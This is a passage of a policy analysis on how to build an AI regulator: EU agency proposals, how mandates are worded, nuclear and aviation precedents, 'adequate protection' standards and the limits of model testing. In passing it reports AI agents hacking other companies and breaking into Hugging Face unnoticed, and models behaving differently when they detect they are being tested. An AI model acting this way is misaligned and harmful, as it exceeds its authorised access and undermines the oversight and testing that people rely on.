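Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but not, for now, for the AI Act. It thinks an agency for the AI Act would carry less legal risk under *Meroni*, because much of the work is checking products against set requirements. It objects to the timing because the rules for AI are still changing quickly and the officials who enforce them also help draft new ones. Bruegel argues that the Commission would write worse laws if those officials moved to an agency.

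This is a reasonable concern, but an agency could lend staff to the European Commission or publish advice on draft laws. Waiting for stable rules could also take a very long time, because AI keeps changing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar problem when it took over the Atomic Energy Commission's rules in 1975, and it spent years rewriting them after the Three Mile Island accident.

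#### A Digital Enforcement Agency

*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) proposes turning an existing EU body, which manages health and digital spending programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency whose remit would include AI. The change would happen during the 2028–2034 budget period. Zenner and Koomen expect less resistance to this than to a new agency. It would still need a founding law and amendments to the AI Act, but no treaty change. Zenner, who wrote the paper in a personal capacity, runs the office of Axel Voss, who tried to delete the call for an agency in 2020.

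The Commission would continue to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. The agency would handle everything after that, including investigations, audits, fines and remedies, and its own board would make the final decisions. This split follows *Meroni* closely. It also leaves the Commission some control over which providers the agency oversees, although the Act limits that control by presuming that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk.

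Zenner and Koomen propose an agency with 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission's enforcement teams. About 140 would work on general-purpose models and data law, covering 10 to 14 companies. By comparison, Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

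The agency would also enforce the rules for platforms and dominant technology companies, so it would be independent but not safety-only. Complaints about app stores and social networks could easily take staff time away from frontier models, as everyday complaints could under the British human rights committee's plan. Zenner and Koomen would give each field its own staff, which should reduce this risk.

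They suggest deadlines modelled on the 12 to 15 months that EU law now allows for cross-border privacy cases. Those deadlines suit the other fields better than AI, because a developer might have replaced the model in question several times by then. The agency would therefore also need an emergency power like the one in the example above. They concede that an agency with strong enforcement powers and little Commission oversight would still be hard to reconcile with the treaties. In the long run they want the treaties changed, which would require the agreement of all 27 member states.

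### The Digital Omnibus and the Commission's case

In November 2025, while others were proposing to take work away from the Commission, it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. These amendments would expand the AI Office's supervisory role, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. The main change concerned AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. Supervision of these systems falls mostly to national authorities. Szczepanski's *AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reported resistance in Parliament to this centralisation.

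The Council also tried to limit the AI Office's duty to act. Agence Europe reported that an early compromise would have required the office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, but a later one only allowed it to. A duty to investigate would have supported the office's independence by making it harder for the Commission to ignore a case for political reasons. The amendments took effect in July 2026 and left the supervision of general-purpose models with the Commission.

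Commission insiders defend the arrangement by citing the benefits of having lawmakers and enforcers in the same institution. Zenner and Koomen reply that this has produced little coordination, since the AI Office and the teams for the other digital laws have struggled to work together on deepfakes. The Commission's legal position is stronger because it can weigh a model's risks and benefits without difficulty under *Meroni*, so it can act in cases that a narrowly drawn agency power would not cover.

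The Commission's weakness is that companies and foreign governments can bargain with it over other matters. Zenner and Koomen note that in 2025 it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta after American tariff threats. Those cases concerned competition in digital markets. The Commission has so far been less timid about AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October 2026 the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happened. If the Commission drops the investigation without publishing its reasons, outsiders will be unable to tell whether it had a weak legal case or wanted to avoid a trade dispute.

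## How the mandate is worded

A regulator can sit outside every economic ministry and still have a legal duty to help the industry grow. What it may consider when it decides about a model depends on how its statute words its purpose. Most statutes use one of four forms:

- Safety alone: the regulator's only purpose is to prevent harm.
- Safety first: the regulator has several purposes, and safety ranks above the others.
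- Balanced: the regulator weighs safety against other aims, such as economic benefit, and none of them ranks first.
- Have regard: the regulator's purpose is safety, but it must also consider innovation or growth.

Only "safety alone" is a safety-only mandate in the strict sense.

| Proposal | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 bill | Safety first | "Primary" purpose is to reduce major security risks; openness also counts for open-source models |
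| Romney bill (S. 5616) | Safety alone | All four purposes concern risk, oversight or compliance |
| Khanna's agency | Safety alone | Certifies that people can contain a model |
| Sunstein's commission | Balanced | Would generally weigh costs and benefits |
| Sanders–Casar department | Safety alone | Protects the public from AI's dangers |
| Merkley's FDA-style agency | Balanced | The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects |
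| FRONTIER Act | Balanced | Auditors judge whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Hassabis's standards body | Safety alone | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| Holmes's AI Authority | Have regard | Must consider British competitiveness |
| European Parliament's 2023 AI Office | Balanced | Aims included wider use of AI |
| Zenner and Koomen's agency | Balanced | Would enforce the AI Act, whose purposes include supporting innovation |

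Khanna, Sunstein, Merkley and Hassabis have described what a regulator would do but have not drafted its statement of purpose, so the form of the mandate could change when someone writes the law. A bill can also mix forms. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, unlike its audits, depends only on the danger. A purpose clause binds only the officials it covers, so the one in the Romney bill would not have bound the Commerce Secretary in appeals by companies.

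### One release decision under each form

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that would be worth $10 billion a year to its users. Testers think the model could help someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. They put the chance of this happening at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year and can't narrow the range.

| Form | The regulator must weigh | It may weigh | It may not |
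|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | The risk of an attack and how well the safeguards work | The cost of a safeguard, if the safety standard allows it | Count the $10 billion in favour of release |
| Safety first | The risk of an attack, before anything else | The $10 billion, when choosing between options that are safe enough | Accept too much risk for the sake of the $10 billion |
| Balanced | Both the risk and the $10 billion | People's particular dread of mass-casualty attacks | Leave out either side |
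| Have regard | The risk of an attack, and the effect on growth | Growth as heavily or as lightly as it can justify | Ignore growth completely |

The balanced form probably leads to release. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million, so 10,000 deaths would be valued at $130 billion. Multiplying that by the testers' estimates gives an expected loss of between $13 million and $1.3 billion a year, well below $10 billion. On these figures, the regulator would approve the model unless the yearly chance of an attack rose to about 1 in 13. Many people would find that much too high, and the regulator could give extra weight to catastrophes. But it would have to defend the extra weight against a company with a precise revenue forecast, while its own estimate of the risk spans a factor of 100.

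Under a safety-only mandate, the regulator would not consider the $10 billion, and its decision would depend on how much risk the law permits. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, the testers' range would extend above and below it. The regulator could reasonably hold the model back until better safeguards or better tests lowered the upper estimate. It is less clear whether the regulator could count lives that the model might save, for instance by speeding up drug research. A duty to "protect the public" might allow this, but a duty to prevent harm from AI probably would not.

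In practice, a regulator with a "safety first" mandate can set a minimum level of safety and consider its other aims above that level. Read literally, the phrase would mean that the smallest risk outweighs any benefit, and an aviation regulator would have to ground every aircraft. If a staged release and a three-month delay were equally safe, an AI regulator with this mandate could choose the staged release because it costs less. It would treat a model below the minimum much as a safety-only regulator would.

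The effect of a duty to have regard to growth is the hardest to predict. The regulator could consider growth, explain that the risk of 10,000 deaths matters more, and refuse a company's request. The company could then sue, claiming that officials had not considered growth properly. In Britain, the Deregulation Act 2015 requires many regulators to have regard to economic growth, and ministers can extend that duty to others by order if Parliament approves. An AI regulator whose statute never mentioned growth could therefore be given a growth duty later, unless Parliament ruled it out.

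### The 1996 change to the aviation mandate

Congress tried to fix the mixed mandate of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by changing only its wording. The 1958 law that created the FAA gave it the job of promoting aviation as well as regulating it. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people aboard. Investigators partly blamed the FAA's poor oversight of the airline's maintenance. According to Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, the transportation secretary then asked Congress to re-examine the agency's two roles.

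That October Congress passed a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate". It added safety and security to the FAA's list of duties as "the highest priorities in air commerce". It also deleted a reference to the development of air commerce and shortened "promoting, encouraging" to "encouraging".

The FAA kept a duty to encourage and develop civil aviation, so its mandate was closer to safety-first than safety-only. Congress also added "including new aviation technology" to that duty. The House wanted to remove the promotional language from another section, but the final law followed the Senate and kept it. That section's new heading still began with "Promotion of civil aeronautics".

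In their report to Congress, the negotiators wrote that they wanted the new words to address "any public perceptions" of a conflict. They did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions".

Later events suggest that the FAA stayed close to the airlines. Frontline's *Timeline* recounts that in 2003 the agency started a programme that called airlines its "customers" and invited them to raise concerns about inspectors' findings. The FAA's former head of aviation safety defended it as a way to make local offices more consistent, and said the public was always the real customer. A congressional investigator thought it gave airlines the impression that they could cut a deal. In 2008 it emerged that Southwest had flown 46 jets that had missed mandatory inspections for cracks, and that FAA inspectors had known and let them fly.

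This is good evidence that putting safety first in a statute does not guarantee strict enforcement. The amendment may still have had an effect, because nobody has compared how often inspectors overlooked such violations before and after 1996. Any effect of the wording would be hard to isolate, since the same act gave the FAA more freedom from the Transportation Department over rules, staff and purchasing.

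### The nuclear changes of 2024 and 2025

The NRC has moved the other way. Its old mission, quoted in World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, was to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety", promote defence and security, and protect the environment. It did not mention the benefits of nuclear power. A 1990 version came closer, describing the safe use of nuclear materials as "a legitimate and important national goal".

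The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to add to its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. Axios' *what advance means for nuclear* (2024) called this perhaps the bill's biggest and most controversial change.

The effect of the new wording depends largely on "unnecessarily". A limit needed for adequate protection is a necessary one, so the NRC could read the wording as an instruction not to waste time. Hanson, who was then the NRC's chair and is the commissioner President Trump dismissed in 2025, took a similar view in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*. He stressed that Congress had preserved the older safety duties and had not changed the agency's independence. The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit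 to Society*, by contrast, describes the whole act's purpose as advancing the benefits of nuclear energy.

In January 2025 the commissioners adopted a new mission statement. The NRC now protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, "for the benefit of society and the environment". Adequate protection is no longer in the statement, though it is still in the law. The staff guidance in the NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025) keeps safety and security as the "North Star" but also asks staff to consider "what can go right" when making decisions.

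Trump went further on 23 May 2025 in an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and in licensing it "shall consider" the benefits of nuclear power to economic and national security. Trump presented this as what Congress had directed, but a duty to facilitate an industry is stronger than a duty not to limit it unnecessarily. He also faulted the NRC for not "efficiently promoting" nuclear energy, a job Congress gave to a different agency in 1974.

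The requirement to consider benefits resembles a British duty to have regard, because Trump did not specify how much weight the benefits should get. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) described the new rules as "balancing safety concerns with the benefits".

The visible effects so far are on procedure:

- In October 2026 the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Companies can support their applications with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has demonstrated. They must still meet the NRC's requirements.
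- Later that month it created faster tracks for disputed licences. Newsroom America reported that most cases should take about a year and the simplest about six months.
- In November it narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes. This is the same committee of outside experts that warned about the Detroit reactor in 1956. Its current chairman supports the change.

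It will take years to learn whether any of this affects safety. The new mission statement probably did not cause these changes by itself, because Trump's order specifically called for all three and set deadlines for the new rules. The wording has somewhat influenced how officials justify their decisions. In the October rule on test data, the NRC said the change would contribute to the "safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, a phrase from the new statement.

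The aviation amendment came with a promise that nothing would change, while the nuclear amendment came with deadlines, staff cuts and a list of rules to rewrite. An AI statute that only declared safety to be the regulator's purpose could easily have as little effect as the aviation amendment. Congress would also need to specify which decisions that purpose governs and require the regulator to explain those decisions in terms of safety.

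### What counts as safety

A safety-only mandate can be narrow or very broad, depending on which harms the statute includes. The Center for AI Policy presented its *Model Legislation* (2024) as a response to "catastrophic risks". The FRONTIER Act is similarly narrow, since it counts only mass casualties or huge losses in a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged 200 teenagers to hurt themselves, each in a separate conversation, would probably not qualify, nor would biased hiring software. The British Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a very broad mandate that covers discrimination and privacy as well as uncontrollable models.

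The broad version has the advantage of covering harms that people already suffer. A regulator with regular cases would also get practice investigating companies, which it might not get while waiting for a catastrophe.

A regulator responsible for many kinds of harm would still have several goals to trade off, even if all of them count as safety, because reducing one harm can increase another. Age checks keep children away from unsuitable chatbots, but they may require adults to hand over identity documents that criminals could steal. Scanning private conversations for bioweapons plans reduces one danger but intrudes on everyone's privacy. The statute could rank the harms, or it could give the frontier regulator a short list of extreme harms and leave the rest to other bodies. A short list seems better for a regulator that oversees only a few developers, provided another body has the power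 to deal with fraud, bias and harm to children.

"Security" needs a definition even more than "safety" does. Trump's order to the NRC treats abundant energy as a matter of national security, which makes promoting the industry a security goal. Officials could make the same argument about AI, since holding back an American model might help China catch up. A statute that aims to be safety-only should therefore define security as only the prevention of attacks, theft and misuse, and exclude the country's competitive position.

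### Would a safety-only regulator refuse too much?

Officials have a bias toward refusing products, because they get blamed for a disaster they allowed while hardly anyone notices the benefits of a product they refused. Critics fear that a safety-only mandate would make this bias worse by forbidding officials to consider those benefits. Trump makes this case against the NRC in the order, accusing it of guarding against "the most remote risks" without regard to the cost. He points out that other energy sources do harm too, for example through pollution. Similarly, people who can't use a new AI model may turn to an older or foreign one with weaker safeguards.

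The order's argument about substitutes is stronger than its evidence that the NRC has failed to license new reactors. Trump notes that only two reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, but the NRC did license new reactors in the 2010s, and most of their owners gave up for commercial reasons. A safety-only AI regulator could take substitutes into account, because harm from a less safe substitute is still harm, but only if its statute lets it compare the risks of refusing a model with the risks of releasing it.

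Advocates of a safety-only mandate reply that elected politicians can weigh the benefits when they decide how much risk to allow, and the regulator can then apply that limit. American air pollution law works roughly this way. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits that protect public health, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency may not consider costs when it sets them. States can consider costs when they choose how to meet the limits. Air pollution has fallen sharply since 1970 while the economy has grown, so a regulator that ignores costs at one stage need not halt industry. The comparison makes AI licensing look slightly better than it should, because companies get years to meet an air pollution limit, while a refused license keeps a model off the market immediately.

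The White House also brought economic arguments back into EPA decisions. In 2011 President Obama had the EPA withdraw a stricter limit on ozone, partly because of the burden on a recovering economy. Sunstein, then at the White House, signed the letter returning the rule to the agency.

The bigger difficulty for AI is that legislators may be unable to write a precise limit. Nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will help someone carry out an attack the way scientists can measure ozone in the air. If Congress wrote only that models must be "acceptably safe", the regulator would have to decide what is acceptable. Officials might then consider economic value privately while giving only safety reasons in public. Sunstein's approach of openly weighing costs and benefits would be more honest.

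Congress could keep the mandate safety-only and still allow exceptions. In 1978, after the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to protect a small fish, Congress let a committee of senior officials exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. An AI regulator would publish its finding that a model was too dangerous, and a similar committee could allow the release anyway if it gave its reasons and recorded its votes. The public would then know who had accepted the risk and for what benefit. Companies would constantly press for exemptions, so Congress would have to make them hard to get.

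## How safe is safe enough: "adequate protection" and other legal standards applied to AI

A regulator with a safety-only mandate still has to decide how much safety to require. Laws on other hazards set the level with short phrases such as "adequate protection" or "unreasonable risk". For an AI developer, the choice of phrase would determine who has to prove what, and whether the cost of a safeguard could justify leaving it out.

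### "Adequate protection" in nuclear law

Under section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC must ensure that a nuclear plant will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress never defined the phrase and, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, left the regulator to work out a practical meaning from its technical expertise.

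For about two decades, the regulator did this without being able to calculate the chance of an accident. In 1956 the AEC told Congress that safety depended on three things: recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents acceptably unlikely, and using containment and distance to protect the public if one happened. Engineers assumed worse conditions than they expected and checked that the plant could withstand them. The first study with a method for calculating the risk came out in October 1975, when dozens of reactors were already running.

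The NRC presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with the rules. If new information reveals a hazard that the rules didn't anticipate, the NRC can demand more. In 1990 the commissioners decided that they did not need a general definition of adequate protection, and called it a "case by case finding" about a particular plant and site.

A company applying for a licence must prove that its plant meets the standard. If the NRC's staff want to change the licence of a plant that is already running, they usually have to justify the change.

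### The 1987 ruling on cost

The question of whether cost matters reached the courts because of "backfits", which are safety changes the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that it would order a backfit only if the gain in safety was substantial and justified the cost. It made an exception for changes a plant needed to reach adequate protection. But it said it would weigh costs when deciding whether to raise its standard for adequate protection.

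The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued. It argued that the NRC could never consider cost when ordering a backfit. In the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the judges rejected that argument but still struck down the rule. They found two levels of safety in the Act:

- Up to adequate protection, the NRC must require whatever is necessary. It may not consider cost when it decides what the standard means or when it applies the standard to a plant.
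- Beyond adequate protection, the NRC may require more under a separate power to "minimize danger to life or property". It doesn't have to use this power, and it may weigh the costs when it does.

The judges added that adequate protection almost certainly does not mean "zero risk".

The D.C. Circuit noted that section 182 does not mention cost, although Congress had written cost-benefit tests into other laws since the 1930s. It also relied on a 1961 Supreme Court case about the Detroit breeder reactor. Three unions had challenged the reactor's construction permit because they feared that the AEC would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the owners had spent heavily on the plant. The Supreme Court let construction continue, partly because the law did not allow the AEC to consider that investment when deciding whether to license the plant to operate. The D.C. Circuit admitted that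 this was a narrower point than the one it was deciding.

In a 1973 decision about the Maine Yankee nuclear plant, the Atomic Energy Commission refused a request from some of the parties to weigh the plant's benefits against its risks. It reasoned that a plant is "no safer because it is needed".

The same reasoning applies well to AI, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous even if it also writes good software. The unions' worry applies too, because a developer that has spent $1 billion training a model will press hard for permission to sell it.

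Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the rule should be struck down but thought his colleagues should not have ruled out cost so broadly. He imagined a severe energy shortage in which closing nuclear plants would cause more deaths, through economic disruption, than a very expensive safety measure would prevent. On the majority's reading, the NRC would have to order the measure anyway. An AI regulator could face a similar problem if a model that failed its standard could speed up work on a vaccine during a pandemic.

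Williams also gave a good reason to let the NRC consider cost when it requires safety beyond the minimum. Some safety devices are cheap to build into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. If the NRC could never consider cost, it would have to require such a device everywhere or nowhere. Retrofitting is less of a problem for AI models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can often add a filter or a monitoring system within days. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't add safeguards to other people's copies. A regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence of safety before it allows the release of weights.

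The NRC rewrote its rule in 1988 to separate the two levels clearly. The court upheld the new version, according to ELR's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

The ruling stops the NRC from accepting less than adequate protection to save money, but the NRC can still drop any requirement it considers unnecessary for adequate protection. In 2026 it moved to end a 2009 rule that required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) gives the explanation that the rule had never been necessary for adequate protection. In July the NRC also proposed to stop requiring companies to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation*.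 The NRC said the proposal would maintain adequate protection. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists February 2027 as the date for the final rule.

Both changes may be sensible. But the NRC decides what is adequate, so outsiders have little basis for checking its assurances. An AI regulator with the same wording in its statute would have the same freedom, and a president who wanted faster releases could appoint people who would use that freedom.

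### Drugs, chemicals, products and British workplaces

Under the US "safe and effective" standard for drugs, the FDA considers a drug's benefits to patients but not its price. It might approve a cancer drug with severe side effects but reject a headache pill with the same ones.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk". If a chemical is already on the market, the EPA has to show that the risk is unreasonable. It once also had to consider costs and choose the least burdensome way to address the risk. In 1991, after the EPA had spent about ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, a federal appeals court threw out most of it, largely because the EPA had not properly considered milder options. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the EPA now ignores cost when it judges the risk and considers it only when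 it chooses a restriction.

The 2016 law treats new chemicals more strictly. A company has to notify the EPA and wait for its finding. If the EPA has too little information to judge the risk, it has to restrict the chemical or keep it off the market.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission also regulates "unreasonable risk", but its law is closer to the old rules for chemicals because the commission has to show that the benefits of a safety rule bear a reasonable relationship to its costs.

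British employers have to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under the usual interpretation, which comes from a 1949 case about a miner killed in an underground collapse, an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

| Standard | Who has the burden of proof | Does cost count? |
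|---|---|---|
| Adequate protection (US nuclear plants) | The company applying for a licence; usually the NRC's staff when they want to change one | Not up to adequate protection; beyond it, yes |
| Safe and effective (US drugs) | The company | No, but benefits to patients do |
| Unreasonable risk (US chemicals) | The EPA for existing chemicals; a new chemical has to wait for the EPA's finding | Not in judging the risk; yes in choosing a restriction |
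| Unreasonable risk (US consumer products) | The Consumer Product Safety Commission | Yes |
| So far as is reasonably practicable (UK) | The employer, in a prosecution | Yes, but it must greatly outweigh the risk |

Suppose a safeguard for a frontier model would cost $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On average, it would save five lives a year, worth $65 million at the $13 million per life used earlier.

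A regulator with the consumer product standard would struggle to require the safeguard, because it costs about three times as much as it saves. A British regulator would have to decide whether that cost is *grossly* disproportionate. Guidance for British nuclear inspectors has suggested factors from about 2 to 10, with the highest factors for serious risks to the public, so the developer would probably have to pay for the safeguard. A regulator modelled on the FDA would ignore the $200 million and consider whether the developer had shown that the model was safe enough without the safeguard.

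Under an adequate protection standard, the result would depend on where the regulator set the minimum level of protection. If it considered a 1 in 1,000 chance too high, the developer would have to add the safeguard or find another way to reduce the risk. If it considered that chance low enough, it could still order the safeguard, but the cost would be a good reason not to.

For AI, the burden of proof probably matters more than the choice between an "adequate protection" standard and an "unreasonable risk" standard. Developers have most of the evidence about their models, and that evidence is often inconclusive. If a regulator had to prove that each model was dangerous, as the EPA had to with asbestos, a model could be out of use before its case ended.

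### The NRC's safety goal, applied to AI

After the Three Mile Island accident, the presidential inquiry urged the NRC to explain how safe it thought reactors should be. The NRC's outside experts proposed trial numerical goals in 1980, and the commissioners adopted a final policy in 1986. Under the policy, an average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. A similar goal limits the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles.

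About 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the first goal works out as follows:

- 0.1% of 5 in 10,000 is 5 in 10 million a year for each person.
- If all 340 million Americans faced that risk, about 170 would die each year on average.
- One event that killed a million people would use up about 6,000 years of those deaths (1,000,000 ÷ 170).

Applying the NRC's goal to AI is only illustrative, because the NRC set it for people living near a plant. Most Americans live much farther away and face a much lower risk, so applying the limit to everyone allows many more deaths than the NRC had in mind.

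A law with a numerical limit would need to specify whether the limit applied to each model, each developer or the whole industry. The model in the last section's example might help someone kill 10,000 people, and testers put the chance at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year. A limit of 170 deaths a year on average would allow such an attack once every 59 years, so the model would pass even at the testers' highest estimate. But if ten equally risky models had to share the limit, each could cause only 17 deaths a year on average, or one attack in about 590 years, and the model would fail at the highest estimate.

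The limit is much stricter for an event that would kill everyone. Each person's risk of dying would then equal the chance of the event, so that chance could be at most 1 in 2 million per year. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next century puts the yearly risk at about 1 in 10,000, which is 200 times the limit.

Averages also count one accident that kills a million people the same as a million accidents that each kill one. According to the NRC history, the outside experts wanted to give large accidents extra weight with a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2. If a regulator raised the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, a million deaths would count as about 16 million, and the 6,000 years would become about 93,000. The commissioners left this idea out of the final goals.

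They also chose not to make meeting the goals a condition for a licence. In 1990 they noted that a sample of plants did better than the goals required, but they thought the calculations were still too uncertain to use as licensing standards. The NRC later noted that the policy was not a regulation, although it influenced decisions about backfits.

For everyday work, the staff used simpler targets. Serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and if it did, the containment should fail less than one time in ten. Even simple targets could be hard to define, and the staff spent years trying to define a "large release" of radioactive material before the commissioners let them give up in 1993.

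An AI regulator could similarly set targets for things that testers can measure, such as how often a determined attacker gets past a model's safeguards, and use a national death rate as a rough check on whether its rules were strict enough. It could make the numbers binding as the methods improved. The nuclear industry took a long time to reach that stage. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes a proposal to require an overall measure of risk for advanced reactors as a departure from earlier practice.

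### How ARI would define "adequate"

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is an August 2026 blueprint for a federal AI law from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Under it, the regulator would define adequacy by setting minimum standards for developers' published safety plans. The rules would cover developers that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

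Each plan would have to address five risks: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests its models, why those tests are good enough, which results would make it act, and when it would notify the government.

The regulator would update the minimum standards on a fixed cycle. It would consider what developers already do, but could require more than any developer has shown to be feasible. The blueprint sets no numerical limit on risk and leaves open whether the regulator would consider cost.

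ARI separates checking whether a developer follows its own plan from checking whether the plan meets the federal standards. The government would do both at first. Private auditors could take over part of the first job if a good market for them developed, but the government would never delegate the second. During a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or deployment. This would prevent it from releasing a model while it argued with the regulator, but a mistaken official could cause an expensive delay.

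Senior officials could immediately halt a developer's work in response to dangers that the standards had not anticipated. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

#### A floor that never falls

Under ARI's plan, the minimum level of safety could rise but never fall. Developers can now weaken their own safety commitments whenever they like, but this rule would stop them from going below the federal minimum. It would also stop the regulator from quietly lowering its standards while claiming that protection was still adequate.

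Some rules turn out to be useless. Suppose the regulator required a filter that blocked every question about dangerous viruses, and later research showed that it hampered vaccine scientists without stopping attackers. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if the public's margin of safety didn't shrink. But someone would have to measure that margin, and when the evidence was unclear the old rule would probably stay. Keeping some useless rules may be acceptable if it prevents a gradual decline in safety, but the burden would grow with every update.

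Congress could still remove the floor by doing nothing, because the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### "Adequate" in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "adequate", but with almost the opposite meaning from nuclear law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), it refers to licensed auditors' test of whether a model's benefits would outweigh its catastrophic risk.

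If two models each have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people, the average loss from each is ten lives a year, or $130 million. If one model is worth $10 billion a year to its users and the other $100 million, an auditor who simply compared benefit with average loss would pass the first and fail the second, although they are equally dangerous. The AEC rejected this approach in the Maine Yankee case. The approach also favours the largest developers, whose models have the most users and therefore the largest benefits to set against the risk.

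Different auditors could also reach different conclusions about the same model, because each would propose its own tests and methods when applying for a licence and the bill has no formula for valuing benefits. The Under Secretary of Commerce could reduce these differences by setting minimum requirements for assessments, and would have to revoke the licence of an auditor whose methods had become obsolete.

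Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the lack of detailed technical standards one of the bill's greatest strengths, because today's tests will soon be out of date. He is right about the tests, but Congress can decide now whether benefits can justify danger, because that is a question of principle that won't go out of date. Congress could define adequate safeguards as those that keep catastrophic risk below a level that the under secretary sets and publishes.

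Only the largest developers would face this test. The next tier would face a lighter audit, which King compares to a professor checking that an essay answers the question without judging its argument. The lighter audit would be much cheaper, but a company with a weak plan could pass every year by following that plan.

### Can anyone test a model well enough?

All these standards depend on evidence, and critics object that tests of AI models cannot yet support a finding that a model is adequately safe. They are largely right, partly for a statistical reason. If testers try to get past a model's safeguards *n* times and never succeed, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 30,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, if people made a million serious attempts to misuse the model in a year, about 100 attempts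 would succeed.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that real attackers behave like the testers. Attackers share tricks and keep working on methods that nearly succeeded. Someone with better tools or more patience may also later get the same model to do things the testers could not, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Estimating the risk of death from test results is harder still. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack, its safeguards fail to stop 1 in 100 of them, and 1 in 100 of those succeed only because of the model's help. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. But if each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. Model tests can measure the safeguards fairly well and the value of the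 help less well, but they provide almost no evidence about how many groups will try.

Nuclear regulators licensed plants for years without precise numerical estimates of risk, so the lack of such estimates for AI does not by itself rule out a safety standard. But engineers knew roughly how much heat and radioactive material a reactor contained, so they could estimate the worst accident and design for it. AI regulators can't do the same, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Even with their advantage, nuclear regulators failed to anticipate the accident at Three Mile Island.

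#### Judging the developer's processes

A regulator could rely less on testing the model and more on inspecting how the developer works. Inspectors can check whether a company protects its model weights from theft, monitors its agents, investigates warnings and lets its safety staff delay a release. This evidence is easier to interpret than a test score. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an inspector who examined its monitoring beforehand might have found the weakness without predicting that attack.

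But a company could follow an excellent plan and still release a model with a dangerous ability that its tests had missed. Inspecting only procedures would also give companies a reason to produce more paperwork instead of better safeguards. ARI's blueprint therefore combines inspections with government tests of the models, since each can reveal problems that the other misses.

#### Putting the burden on the developer

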